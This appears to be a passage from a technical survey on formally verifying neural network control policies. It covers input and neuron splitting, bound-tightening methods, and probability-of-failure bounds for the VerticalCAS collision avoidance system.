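Most verifiers that split use some version of this loop, another form of branch and bound:

1. Put the whole region on a list.
2. Take a region from the list and bound the policy's output over it.
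3. If the bound lies inside the acceptable set, the property holds throughout that region. Discard it.
4. Otherwise, run the policy on one or more states in the region. If an output is bad, stop and report a violation.
5. If the region has reached a minimum size, set it aside as undecided. If not, split it in two and put both halves on the list.
6. Repeat until the list is empty or time runs out.

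If the list empties and nothing is undecided, the property holds on the whole original region, because the discarded pieces cover it. If the loop stops early, the property is still proved on the pieces discarded so far.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, a tool built around this loop. By default, it tests the midpoint of each undecided piece for a violation. On the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and in four hours it proved a property on which Reluplex had timed out after five days. Some of the speed comes from checking pieces in parallel. Some pieces need many more cuts than others, so ReluVal moves work from busy threads to idle ones as it runs.

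The number of pieces depends heavily on the bounding method. Suppose we want to prove that the saturating policy's output never exceeds 0.51. With α-CROWN, the loop bounds three regions: the whole region, which is undecided, and its two halves. With interval arithmetic, it soon proves [−1, 0] and [0, 0.5], but [0.5, 1] is difficult. The two neurons cancel there, and interval arithmetic ignores this. For a piece from a to a + w, it computes

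[a, a + w] − [a − 0.5, a + w − 0.5] = [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w].

Getting within 0.01 of the true value requires w to be at most 0.01, which takes 50 equal pieces. Repeated halving produces 64. The loop bounds 131 regions in total, including the larger ones.

If the limit is exactly 0.5, the property is true but the interval version never finishes, because the upper bound on each piece of [0.5, 1] is 0.5 + w, which is always above the limit. So when the bounds are loose on every piece, splitting can only prove properties that hold with some margin.

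Interval bounds never loosen when a region shrinks, as Wang and colleagues prove, but CROWN's bounds can. For example, on −1.1 ≤ x ≤ 1, CROWN's adaptive rule sets the slope of the first neuron's lower bound to 0, and the lower bound on the output is −0.5. On the smaller region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the rule sets that slope to 1, and the lower bound on the output drops to −1. A verifier can avoid this loosening by intersecting the new bound with the larger region's bound.

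### How fast the bounds tighten

For interval arithmetic, the looseness shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces. Wang and colleagues show that each network has a constant L such that a region of width w has an output interval at most Lw wide. If we cut each side of the region into N slices, each small box has an output interval at most Lw/N wide. That interval contains at least one true output, so it can't extend past the true range by more than Lw/N at either end, and the total looseness is at most 2Lw/N. Halving this bound requires doubling N. With d state variables, the guarantee requires every combination of slices, which makes N^d boxes, although the paper describes this as splitting into N pieces.

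Linear bounds are exact on any piece with no unstable neurons, because the network is a linear function there. On other pieces, the gap between a neuron's upper line and the ReLU graph is at most a quarter of the neuron's input range. This gap also shrinks only in proportion to the piece's width, so the worst piece improves no faster than with interval arithmetic. But each neuron switches along a surface, and the share of small pieces that the surface crosses is also proportional to their width. The average looseness over the region therefore falls with the square of the width.

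For smooth functions such as tanh, every piece improves at this faster rate. If tanh curves in only one direction over a neuron's input range of width w, the chord and the tangent at the midpoint both stay within about 0.1w² of the curve, so halving the range cuts this error bound to a quarter.

### Which side to cut

The simplest plan is a uniform grid, which divides every side of the region into equal parts before any bounding starts. It is easy to run in parallel but spends as much time on easy states as on hard ones. A common adaptive rule is to halve the longest side of each undecided box. This prevents long, thin boxes, but the choice of side doesn't depend on the policy.

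ReluVal multiplies the length of each side of the region by the largest gradient of the output along that side, and cuts the side with the highest product. It bounds the gradient by working backwards through the network. An active neuron passes the gradient on unchanged, an inactive neuron sets it to zero, and an unstable neuron multiplies it by the interval [0, 1].

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why the choice of split matters. A policy receives the distance x to another aircraft, from 4 to 6, and an angle y, from 1 to 5. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and its output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too loose to decide the property.

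- Cutting the angle at 3 gives [2, 16] and [6, 20], which proves the property.
- Cutting the distance at 5 gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], which does not.

The output is really x + 2y, so the gradient is 1 for distance and 2 for angle. Multiplying these by the side lengths gives scores of 2 for distance and 8 for angle, so the rule correctly cuts the angle. The longest-side rule also cuts the angle, but only because of the units. If we measured distance in units a tenth as large, it would run from 40 to 60, and the longest-side rule would cut distance instead. The score for distance would still be 2, because its gradient would shrink to 0.1.

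In this example, ReluVal wouldn't need to split the region. If the gradient bounds show that the output always rises, or always falls, along a side, the output's minimum and maximum are at the two ends of that side. Here the output rises with both variables, so running the policy at (4, 1) and (6, 5) gives the exact range [6, 16].

A weakness of the gradient rule is that it measures how much the output changes rather than how loose the bound is. For the policy 10x + ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 0.5), with both variables between −1 and 1, the rule gives x a score of 20 and y a score of 2, but all the looseness comes from y. Checking for monotone variables helps here because the output always rises with x.

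A greedy rule avoids the problem by trying each cut, bounding both halves and keeping the best. *PREMAP* (2024), by Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang and colleagues, uses such a rule for a related task, approximating the set of states in which the policy takes a chosen action. The approximation can be inner, containing only such states, or outer, containing all of them. Either kind is a union of polytopes (flat-sided shapes), one for each piece of the region. They report that cutting the longest side does little to improve the approximation's volume. Their rule tries a cut along every variable and scores each one by the resulting volume.

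Early on, every candidate cut may produce an empty inner approximation and so score zero. *PREMAP* therefore uses a smoothed score that also measures how close sampled states come to satisfying the constraints. On three control tasks, this score needed 44% fewer polytopes and 51% less time on average than scoring by volume alone. With d variables, any greedy rule bounds 2d candidate halves to make one cut. For an image classifier with 784 inputs, this can exceed a graphics processor's memory.

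Some policies allow other tests for whether to split a cell. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a verifier can compare the policy's advisories at the cell's corners.

### Which region to cut first

The order in which the verifier splits pieces matters if a violation exists or if the verifier will run out of time. Otherwise it hardly matters, because the verifier has to deal with every undecided piece eventually. *PREMAP* always splits the piece with the largest difference in volume between the approximation and the true set. It estimates this difference from samples, but a bad estimate only affects the order of splitting, because the polytopes come from sound linear bounds.

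Simulation can guide the search when the goal is a tight output bound rather than a proof of a specific property. The verifier runs the policy on sample states and draws a box around the outputs. If the bound computed for a piece of the input region lies inside this box, the piece doesn't loosen the overall bound and doesn't need splitting. A greedy version splits the piece whose bound extends furthest outside the box. Poor samples waste time but can't make the result unsound.

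Branch and bound can discard even more pieces when the verifier only needs a maximum. The saturating policy outputs 0.5 at x = 0.75, so its maximum is at least 0.5. The upper bound on [−1, 0] is 0, so the maximum can't be there and the verifier can discard that piece. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) applies this to a control loop. The method divides the box of starting states and finds how far the system can move in each of several directions. The search can stop once the upper bound is within a chosen distance of a value the system can reach.

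### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

A verifier can also split on whether an unstable neuron is active or inactive. In either case the neuron is linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation. This can be much more efficient than splitting the input region when the boundary between the two cases runs diagonally to the input axes.

The braking controller from the previous section computes max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), with both demands between 0 and 1. Its linear upper bound is 1.5, but its true maximum is 1. A single split on the ReLU neuron gives the exact maximum, because the output is x when x ≥ y and y otherwise, and neither can exceed 1.

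Cutting the input box only approaches this answer. Any square on the diagonal still has an unstable neuron, and if its sides have length w, the upper bound is w/2 too high. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1.01. If the loop halves both sides each time, it proves the property on three of the four new squares and continues only with the one in the top corner. It finishes the proof after six rounds, having bounded 25 squares, while a uniform grid would need 2,500.

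A complication of splitting on a neuron is that the two cases are usually not boxes. Suppose the verifier splits the saturating policy on its second neuron and considers the active case, x ≥ 0.5. The output is then ReLU(x) − (x − 0.5). If the verifier keeps the old upper line for the first neuron, 0.5x + 0.5, the upper bound on the output is 1 − 0.5x. Over the whole region, this bound reaches 1.5 at x = −1. It is looser than the bound before the split, and x = −1 is not in the active case.

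β-CROWN, an extension of α-CROWN, solves this with a multiplier. It adds β(x − 0.5) to the upper bound, with β at least 0. The added term is never negative when x ≥ 0.5, so the bound remains valid for the active case. With β = 0.5, x cancels and the upper bound falls to 0.75. For lower bounds, the verifier subtracts the term instead. It searches for good multipliers by gradient descent, just as α-CROWN searches for slopes.

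Like the exact methods in the previous section, neuron splitting always gives an answer with enough time, but n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n cases.

*PREMAP* compares the two kinds of splitting on three controllers with four to eight inputs. The goal was an inner approximation covering at least 75% of the true set.

| Controller | Input splitting | Neuron splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 polytopes, 4.2 s | 106 polytopes, 12.6 s |
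| Landing a spacecraft | 36 polytopes, 35.1 s | 134 polytopes, 14.2 s |
| Rejoining an aircraft formation | 2 polytopes, 3.6 s | 226 polytopes, 34.9 s |

Input splitting always needed fewer pieces than neuron splitting, because one cut can make several neurons stable at once. It was slower for the spacecraft, though, because trying all the possible cuts took a long time. For policies with many inputs, such as camera images, neuron splitting is usually the better choice. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), a follow-up to *PREMAP*, concentrates on neuron splitting because input splitting works less well on larger input domains. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT can split inputs for small problems and splits neurons for larger networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

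### Clipping away what is already proved

In the β-CROWN example, the upper bound was still 0.25 too high because the first neuron's line was drawn for x anywhere from −1 to 1. In the active case x is at least 0.5, so the verifier can shrink the region to [0.5, 1]. The first neuron is then active as well, and the output is exactly 0.5.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, turn this into a general method. They start from a linear constraint a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d + c ≤ 0 that every remaining state must satisfy. For each variable with a positive coefficient, the constraint gives a new upper limit:

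xᵢ ≤ (−c − mᵢ)/aᵢ,

where mᵢ is the smallest value that the other variables' terms can add up to in the box. A negative coefficient gives a lower limit in the same way. With one constraint, this produces the smallest box that contains all the remaining states. The authors call it relaxed clipping.

When splitting inputs, the verifier can use a bound that failed on the whole region to narrow the part that still needs checking. For example, CROWN's adaptive rule gave f(x) ≥ 0.75x − 0.25 for the saturating policy on the whole region. This bound doesn't prove f(x) ≥ −0.1 everywhere, but it does for x ≥ 0.2, so only [−1, 0.2] remains. The second neuron is inactive there, and the next CROWN bound proves the property without a split. In practice, Clip-and-Verify splits the box first and then clips each half in this way, which usually removes more.

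After clipping, the verifier can evaluate its stored linear bounds on the smaller box, which is much faster than computing new ones. For a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per piece instead of 10.

Complete clipping is tighter but takes more work. It uses the constraints directly to bound each selected neuron, instead of replacing the remaining states with a box. With a single constraint, it can find the best multiplier exactly by sorting one value for each input. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a standard linear programming solver, with similar accuracy.

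Zhou and colleagues tested both versions by adding them to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the methods above. The table shows the number of pieces and the total time for three sets of properties. The first set covers controllers with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity used to prove that a system is stable. The relaxed results include clipping after the split. The table omits the published times without clipping because they come from a competition.

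| Properties | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov-stable control | 142.3 million | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks for computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest pieces, but it was fastest only for the Lyapunov properties, where it reduced their number by 96%. For the computer systems, it removed few more pieces than relaxed clipping and took more than twice as long. Complete clipping can be essential on harder problems. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to prove stability for two quadrotor tasks within three days, but with complete clipping it proved both.

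### Tightening neurons without splitting

Splitting takes especially heavy computation in a control loop, because the verifier has to follow each piece through repeated evaluations of the policy. *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) keeps the region whole and improves the relaxation of selected neurons instead. The method first approximates each neuron's activation function with a straight line plus an error. If the property remains undecided, it replaces some of the lines with parabolas, then cubics, and so on. It represents the resulting curved sets with polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of a zonotope's coefficients.

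For ReLU between −1 and 1, the best straight line has an error of 0.25, and the best parabola, 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625, has an error of 0.0625. Splitting the interval at 0 would remove the error. Polynomials are better suited to smooth functions such as tanh, which have no corner to fit.

The method scores each neuron by multiplying its approximation error by the sensitivity of the policy's output to that neuron. Ladner and Althoff compared this score with five others on random networks of different depths, ten for each depth. On the shallowest networks, choosing neurons at random was as good as the best method. At every greater depth, the combined score gave the tightest result most often, on six to ten of the ten networks. Using the error alone tended to refine the early layers too much.

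They also found that refining a whole layer was usually better than refining individual neurons. The highest polynomial order in a layer determines how many terms the layer's set needs, so refining the other neurons to the same order adds no more terms.

In one test, a quadrotor had to settle at a target height within five seconds. Verification using straight-line approximations was inconclusive after 15 seconds of computation. With the first layer refined once, the property was proved in 296 seconds. POLAR, the only other tool Ladner and Althoff knew could prove it, took 1,533 seconds.

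A polynomial of order k can turn h terms into about h^k. The tool must then merge small terms to save memory, which loosens the overapproximation further. If it raises the orders too far, the set can grow uncontrollably.

### How the number of pieces grows

Suppose that each of d state variables runs from 0 to 1 and the verifier needs cells of width e. A uniform grid has 1/e slices along each side, so it has e^(−d) cells. An adaptive method may need cells this small only along a boundary, such as the surface where a policy switches from one action to another. This surface has one dimension fewer than the state space, so it crosses about e^(−(d−1)) cells. The method also bounds larger cells before splitting them, but this doesn't change the rate, because each round of halving produces about 2^(d−1) times as many boundary cells as the one before. For two or more variables, the method therefore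 does most of its work in the last round.

With e = 0.01, and leaving out constant factors, the numbers are:

| State variables | Uniform grid | Refinement along a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 10 billion |

In every row, adaptive refinement uses one hundredth as many cells as a uniform grid, the same reduction as removing one state variable. But each additional variable still multiplies the number of cells by 100. For a policy with six variables, a million cells allow 10 slices per side with a uniform grid and about 16 with boundary refinement.

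The saving depends on how much of the region has both a loose bound and an output close to the limit. The braking controller's output reaches its maximum along two edges of the square, but its bound is loose only on the diagonal. Only the top corner has both problems, so each round of halving added only four squares. The saturating policy stays near its limit throughout [0.5, 1], so the interval version had to refine all of it and adaptive splitting saved nothing there. This could easily happen with a real controller, because engineers often limit an actuator's output and the policy may hold it at that limit across a large part of the state space. A tighter relaxation then helps more than further splitting.

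Neuron splitting replaces exponential growth in the input dimension d with exponential growth in the number of unstable neurons. These rates explain why input splitting suits a policy with four state variables and hundreds of neurons but fails for one that receives an image. They don't prove that every possible verifier must be this slow.

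## Policies with discrete actions: from cells to a bound on the probability of failure

Splitting can prove a property of a single decision. But a collision avoidance policy makes a new decision every second, and aircraft don't respond in a perfectly predictable way. An analysis that allows for every possible response will often find a series of accelerations that ends in a collision, and must then label the system unsafe, however improbable that series is. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues published a method that instead computes an upper bound on the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The method lists the actions that the policy could take in each cell, then uses these lists to compute the bound.

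They applied it to VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems. VerticalCAS tells an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its state has five variables:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft, from −8,000 to 8,000 feet
- the aircraft's vertical speed, from −100 to 100 feet per second
- the intruder's vertical speed, with the same range
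- the time until the two are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, from 0 to 40 seconds
- the previous advisory

There are nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" and "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each previous advisory has its own network, so each network has only four inputs, followed by five hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons. A failure is a near mid-air collision, which here means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when the countdown reaches zero.

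### Listing the actions in each cell

An advisory belongs on a cell's list if the network could give it the highest value at some point in the cell. Suppose a verifier bounds the value of "climb" between 2 and 5 and the value of "do not climb" between 1 and 4. The intervals overlap, so they don't rule out either advisory. But the two values may rise and fall together, with "climb" always at least 0.5 higher. A verifier that bounds the difference between the values can detect this and drop "do not climb" from the list.

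To stay sound, the verifier drops an advisory from a cell only when it has proved that the policy never chooses it there. Katz and colleagues used ReluVal for these checks.

The procedure follows the splitting loop from the previous section, but splits any cell whose list has more than one advisory, until the cells reach a minimum size. The verifier only needs to check each piece for the advisories that were possible in the larger cell.

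The simplest way to split a cell is to halve every side, which turns a cell with four variables into 16 smaller ones. A faster way is to run the network at the cell's corners first. If two corners give different advisories, the list must contain at least two, so the procedure can split the cell without calling the verifier. The corners also show which sides to cut. For example, if the advisory never changes between corners that differ only in the intruder's vertical speed, the procedure leaves that side whole.

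Even if all the corners agree, the procedure still calls the verifier, because the policy might choose another advisory somewhere inside the cell. The corner test therefore saves time without affecting soundness.

Katz and colleagues timed both methods on a single processor, using the full problem and a reduced version with the intruder's vertical speed fixed at −90 feet per second. They chose this fast descent because most of the looseness in their first experiments seemed to occur at high vertical speeds.

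| Splitting method | Reduced problem | Full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimated) |
| Halve every side | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Check the corners first | 5.5 s | 656 s |

On both problems, checking the corners made the procedure about four times as fast as halving every side. It was about 43 times as fast as a uniform grid on the reduced problem and 24 times as fast on the full one. These savings depend on the policy giving the same advisory across large areas. A policy that switched everywhere would force the procedure to split every cell down to the minimum size. The number of corners doubles with each added input, from 16 for four inputs to more than a million for 20, so for larger policies Katz and colleagues suggest using ReluVal's gradient rule to choose which sides to split.

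### The worst-case recursion

The second stage uses a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. It usually also has rewards, and engineers use it to find the policy that collects the most reward. To check an existing policy, we can replace the rewards with the probability of failure.

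If we knew the policy's action in every state, this probability would follow a simple rule. It is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state s it is

P(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ P(sᵢ),

where the action has several possible outcomes, and outcome i has probability pᵢ and leads to state sᵢ.

With cells, two things are uncertain. The policy could take any action on the cell's list, and an outcome could lead to any of several cells, depending on where in the cell the system started. The method assumes the worst in both cases:

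P(c) = max over a in A(c) of [ Σᵢ pᵢ × max over c′ in Nᵢ of P(c′) ]

Here A(c) is the list of actions for cell c, and Nᵢ is the set of cells the system could be in after action a and outcome i. Every cell that overlaps the unsafe region gets P(c) = 1.

P(c) is at least the true probability of failure from every state in the cell. Neither maximum can be too low, because the true action is on the list and the true next state lies in one of the cells in Nᵢ.

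Value iteration solves the equation by starting with P(c) = 1 for the unsafe cells and 0 for the others, then applying the formula to every cell repeatedly until the values stop changing. After k rounds, P(c) bounds the probability of failure within k steps, so stopping too early could miss later failures. In VerticalCAS, the countdown falls by one every second, so every encounter ends within 40 steps.

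Katz and colleagues illustrate the calculation with the agent that moves about a square with a pit in the middle. The ground is slippery. The agent moves one unit in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7, and one unit in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. In one cell, above and to the right of the pit, they consider the action "up". The agent could land in several cells after each move, and these have different values of P:

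| Move | Probability | Lowest P | Highest P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |

The recursion uses the highest values, which gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.028. The lowest values would give 0.015.

Suppose the cell's list also contained "left". The same four moves are possible, but the agent now goes left with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.1. The total for "left" is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.106, so the bound for the whole cell rises to this value.

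### Two sources of looseness

Policy looseness comes from cells that list more than one action, because the recursion uses the worst of those actions throughout the cell. Transition looseness arises because the recursion sends every outcome to the worst cell it could reach.

Transition looseness can make the bound useless even when every list has exactly one action. Suppose the intruder will pass in three seconds, and the vertical gap shrinks by exactly 100 feet each second. If the gap is now between 800 and 1,200 feet, the aircraft will pass 500 to 900 feet apart, so the true probability of a near collision is 0. With cells 400 feet wide, the recursion goes as follows:

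1. After one second the gap is 700 to 1,100 feet. This overlaps the cell from 400 to 800, which is the worst case, so the recursion continues from the whole of that cell.
2. After two seconds the gap is 300 to 700 feet, which overlaps the cell from 0 to 400.
3. After three seconds the gap could be anything below 300 feet. This includes gaps under 100 feet, so the bound is 1.

At each step, the recursion discards information about where in the cell the aircraft could be, and the error adds up. With cells 200 feet wide, the worst cell after three seconds runs from 200 to 400 feet, and the bound is 0.

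Splitting cells reduces both kinds of looseness, but the first stage of the method splits only cells where the policy's action is uncertain. Katz and colleagues therefore added two tests to find more cells to split during value iteration.

For each outcome of an action, the transition test subtracts the lowest P among the cells that outcome could reach from the highest. It splits the cell if the largest of these differences exceeds a threshold. For the action "up" in the slippery square, the outcome of moving down has the largest difference, 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10.

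The action test applies to cells with several actions on their list. The verifier splits such a cell if the highest and lowest totals for its actions differ by more than a threshold. For "up" and "left", the difference is 0.106 − 0.028 = 0.078. After a split, the verifier makes a new list for each piece.

Neither test splits cells that have reached the minimum size. Both ignore large areas where failure is very unlikely whatever the policy does, so the small cells are concentrated where a collision is a real danger. One weakness of the transition test is that it doesn't account for the probability of each outcome. The move down has a probability of 0.1, so removing its whole range of 0.10 would lower the cell's bound by only 0.01.

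### What each kind of refinement achieved

Katz and colleagues used five processor cores to measure the effect of each test on the reduced problem. The last column is the highest bound on the probability of a near collision among all cells with 40 seconds left on the countdown.

| Refinement | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action lists only | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Transition test, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
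| Transition test, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Transition test, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Both tests, thresholds 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Refining the policy alone gave a bound of 1.0, which holds for any system. Most of the improvement came from the transition test. Lowering the test's threshold from 0.1 to 0.005 produced about four times as many cells and cut the bound to a twelfth. Adding the action test took four times as long and lowered the bound by only another 12%.

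Katz and colleagues suggest that the action test added little because the first stage had already dealt with most of the policy looseness. The experiment didn't include the action test alone, so we can't tell how the two tests compare when each starts from the same cells. The action test might help more with a policy that switches actions often in dangerous areas.

A uniform grid at the minimum cell size would have needed 236 million cells, about 20 times as many as the run with both tests. So adaptive refinement saved a lot of work, but only when it targeted the kind of looseness that was weakening the bound.

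### The full system and the comparison with simulation

On the full problem, the method proved that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from any state with 40 seconds left. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores, although making the initial action lists takes only about 11 minutes on one processor. To save time, Katz and colleagues gradually raised the threshold of the action test during the run.

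The highest bound was for a cell in which both aircraft are descending quickly. The intruder is about 660 feet below and descending at about 78 feet per second, while the aircraft above it is descending at almost 100. If neither changed its speed, the upper aircraft would reach the intruder's altitude in about 30 seconds. Less extreme starting states had lower bounds, such as 0.0473 when both aircraft are in level flight.

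The figure of 0.0605 applies to encounters that start in the worst possible state. The method doesn't estimate how often these occur, which a regulator would need to know to work out the risk per flight. If the requirement were a probability below 0.05, the verdict for the worst cell would be "undecided".

To see how loose the bounds were, Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 random simulations from each of various starting states and used the share that ended in failure as a Monte Carlo estimate of the probability of failure. As a second comparison, they computed failure probabilities for the lookup table that the networks were trained to imitate, using the ordinary recursion and interpolating between the table's entries.

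In the level-flight comparison, the bound was never below either estimate and stayed close to both as the countdown increased. The dangerous region had the same shape in all three sets of results but was slightly larger in the bounds. This is good evidence that the method's bounds are fairly tight in these states, though these are only a few slices of a much larger state space. Estimates from a thousand simulations are also imprecise when the probability is small. If the true probability is 0.03, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.005.

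Early in the project, the method also revealed an error in how the researchers had generated the policy. They say the error would have been easy to overlook.

### What the guarantee assumes about the aircraft

In the model behind the bound, each aircraft has three possible accelerations every second, so each advisory has up to nine outcomes. The intruder accelerates upwards at an eighth of the strength of gravity (g/8), downwards at g/8, or not at all, each with probability 1/3. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the other aircraft's accelerations are:

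- g/3 upwards with probability 0.5
- g/2 upwards with probability 0.3
- g/3 downwards with probability 0.2

The last option represents a pilot who responds in the wrong direction. The aircraft also follows the previous advisory instead of the current one, which represents a short delay. Katz and colleagues consider this a conservative model of how an aircraft responds.

The model is less conservative about responses that last. In the model, the accelerations in one second don't depend on those in the second before, so the probability that an intruder accelerates upwards for ten seconds in a row is only (1/3)^10, about 1 in 59,000. At g/8 this would bring it from level flight to a climb of about 2,400 feet per minute, which a real aircraft might do deliberately. The probability that a pilot responds in the wrong direction for five seconds in a row is only 0.00032 in the model, but a pilot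 who has misread an advisory could easily do this. If such behaviour is common, the true probability of a near collision could be higher than the bound.

The model also assumes that the policy receives the state without sensor errors and that the countdown falls by exactly one every second. The recursion could include other random effects, as long as each action still has finitely many outcomes with known probabilities.

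### Policies that choose at random

VerticalCAS always gives the same advisory in the same state, but some policies choose their actions at random. For example, a network might choose "left" with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2. Such policies usually have a softmax output layer, which gives action j the probability

exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)),

where z₁ to zₖ are the network's outputs for the k actions. This is never zero, so a list of possible actions would contain every action in every cell, and the recursion would assume that the policy always takes the worst one.

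*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) bounds the probability of each action instead. For each region, a mixed-integer program finds the exact lowest and highest value of each network output. An action is most likely when its own output is highest and all the others are lowest, so these values give an upper bound on its probability. The lower bound uses the action's own lowest output and the highest values of the others.

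The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. To bound the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps, the solver chooses, at each step, the worst probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1.

Bounding each output separately loses the relationship between the outputs. Suppose a policy has two actions, and both outputs equal x, with x between 0 and 1, so each action always has a probability of 0.5. The separate bounds also allow an output of 1 for one action and 0 for the other, so they give each action a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. If the first action leads to failure with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the true probability of failure is 0.5, but the interval method gives 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.68. This bound is loose, but tighter than the 0.9 that a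 list of possible actions would give.

Bacci and Parker refine a region until no action's probability range is wider than a threshold. They first run the policy on 1,000 random states in the region. If an action's probability already varies by more than the threshold across these samples, they split the region without solving any mixed-integer programs, for the same reason that Katz and colleagues check the corners. The samples also help choose the cut, which should separate states where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely.

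The regions are template polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes whose faces can point only in directions from a fixed list. A rectangle is the simplest kind, and an octagon adds diagonal faces. The list can also contain directions chosen to match the boundaries in a particular policy. These shapes can fit the states the system reaches more closely than boxes can, which reduces transition looseness.

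In one test, a policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps by choosing when to hit it with a paddle. The bound on the probability of failure was 0.63 after 30 minutes of computation with rectangles, and 0 after 33 minutes with octagons. The policy was therefore completely safe, and almost all of the 0.63 was an overestimate.

The table shows results for a second test, in which a car had to go seven steps without hitting the car in front. Every run split regions until no action's range was wider than 0.33. The runs with merging reused an earlier region whenever it contained the new one, which saves work but loosens the bound.

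| Shape | With merging | Without merging |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.084, 85 min | 0.040, 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.078, 60 min | 0.031, 152 min |
| General templates | 0.47, 70 min | 0.038, 113 min |

Octagons gave the tightest bound in both columns and were faster than rectangles. The general templates did badly with merging. Bacci and Parker think this is because the templates group large areas together, and these areas eventually overlap the unsafe region.

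For a third system, an inverted pendulum with three possible actions, they could check at most six steps, and they spent most of the time building the model rather than solving it. The horizon for VerticalCAS was 40 steps, but its dynamics are simpler and the analysis took much more computing time. Katz and colleagues divide the whole state space into cells and get a bound for every starting state, whereas Bacci and Parker follow the system outwards from one starting region and never analyse states that it can't reach.

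### Intervals or sets of cells

The recursion for VerticalCAS gives each outcome a fixed probability and then picks the worst cell that outcome could reach. Another option is to use intervals, with a lower and upper bound on the probability of landing in each cell. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) prove that, with the same cells, keeping the set of cells each outcome could reach is always at least as tight as using intervals. They call a model that keeps these sets a set-valued Markov decision process.

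One of their examples shows why. A system can land in any of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 in a row. A random disturbance falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 0.2. In the first range the system lands in cell 1 or 2, in the second it lands in cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, where it lands in cell 5 or 6.

Suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 always lead to failure and the others are safe. The interval for cell 1 is 0 to 0.2, because only one range can reach it. For cells 2 and 3 it is 0 to 0.4. The solver can therefore put probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on the three bad cells, which gives a bound of 1. This assignment is impossible, because the last two ranges never lead to any of these cells. The set-valued model excludes it and gives a bound of 0.6, because only the first three ranges can end in failure.

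The set-valued model is also easier to solve, because the solver picks the worst cell in each set, as the VerticalCAS recursion does, and doesn't need linear programming. However, the model takes more memory, because it stores a set of cells for every combination of cell, action and disturbance range.

Shrinking the cells doesn't guarantee that these bounds approach the true probability. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) note in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that a finer division of the state space can make a bound worse. They prove that the bounds from set-valued models converge to the true probability as both the cells and the disturbance ranges become small. Interval models built from the same information have no such guarantee.

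The proof requires the next state to have a smooth enough probability distribution, with no single point having positive probability. Suppose that from some state the agent always lands exactly on the edge of the pit, and that the edge is safe. Any cell around this state, however small, also contains states from which the agent falls in, so the bound for this state stays at 1 although its true probability of failure is 0. With a smooth distribution, the probability of landing exactly on the edge is 0.

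VerticalCAS has only a finite number of outcomes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Both papers also address controller design, where the algorithm chooses the best action for each cell. Checking a fixed network adds the policy looseness in cells where the network switches between actions.

### Comparing the network with its lookup table

Action lists can also help prove that the network agrees with the lookup table, which may be enough if engineers trust the table. A "safety net" stores the table's advisory for inputs where the network might be wrong. The system checks this smaller table first and runs the network only if the current input isn't there.

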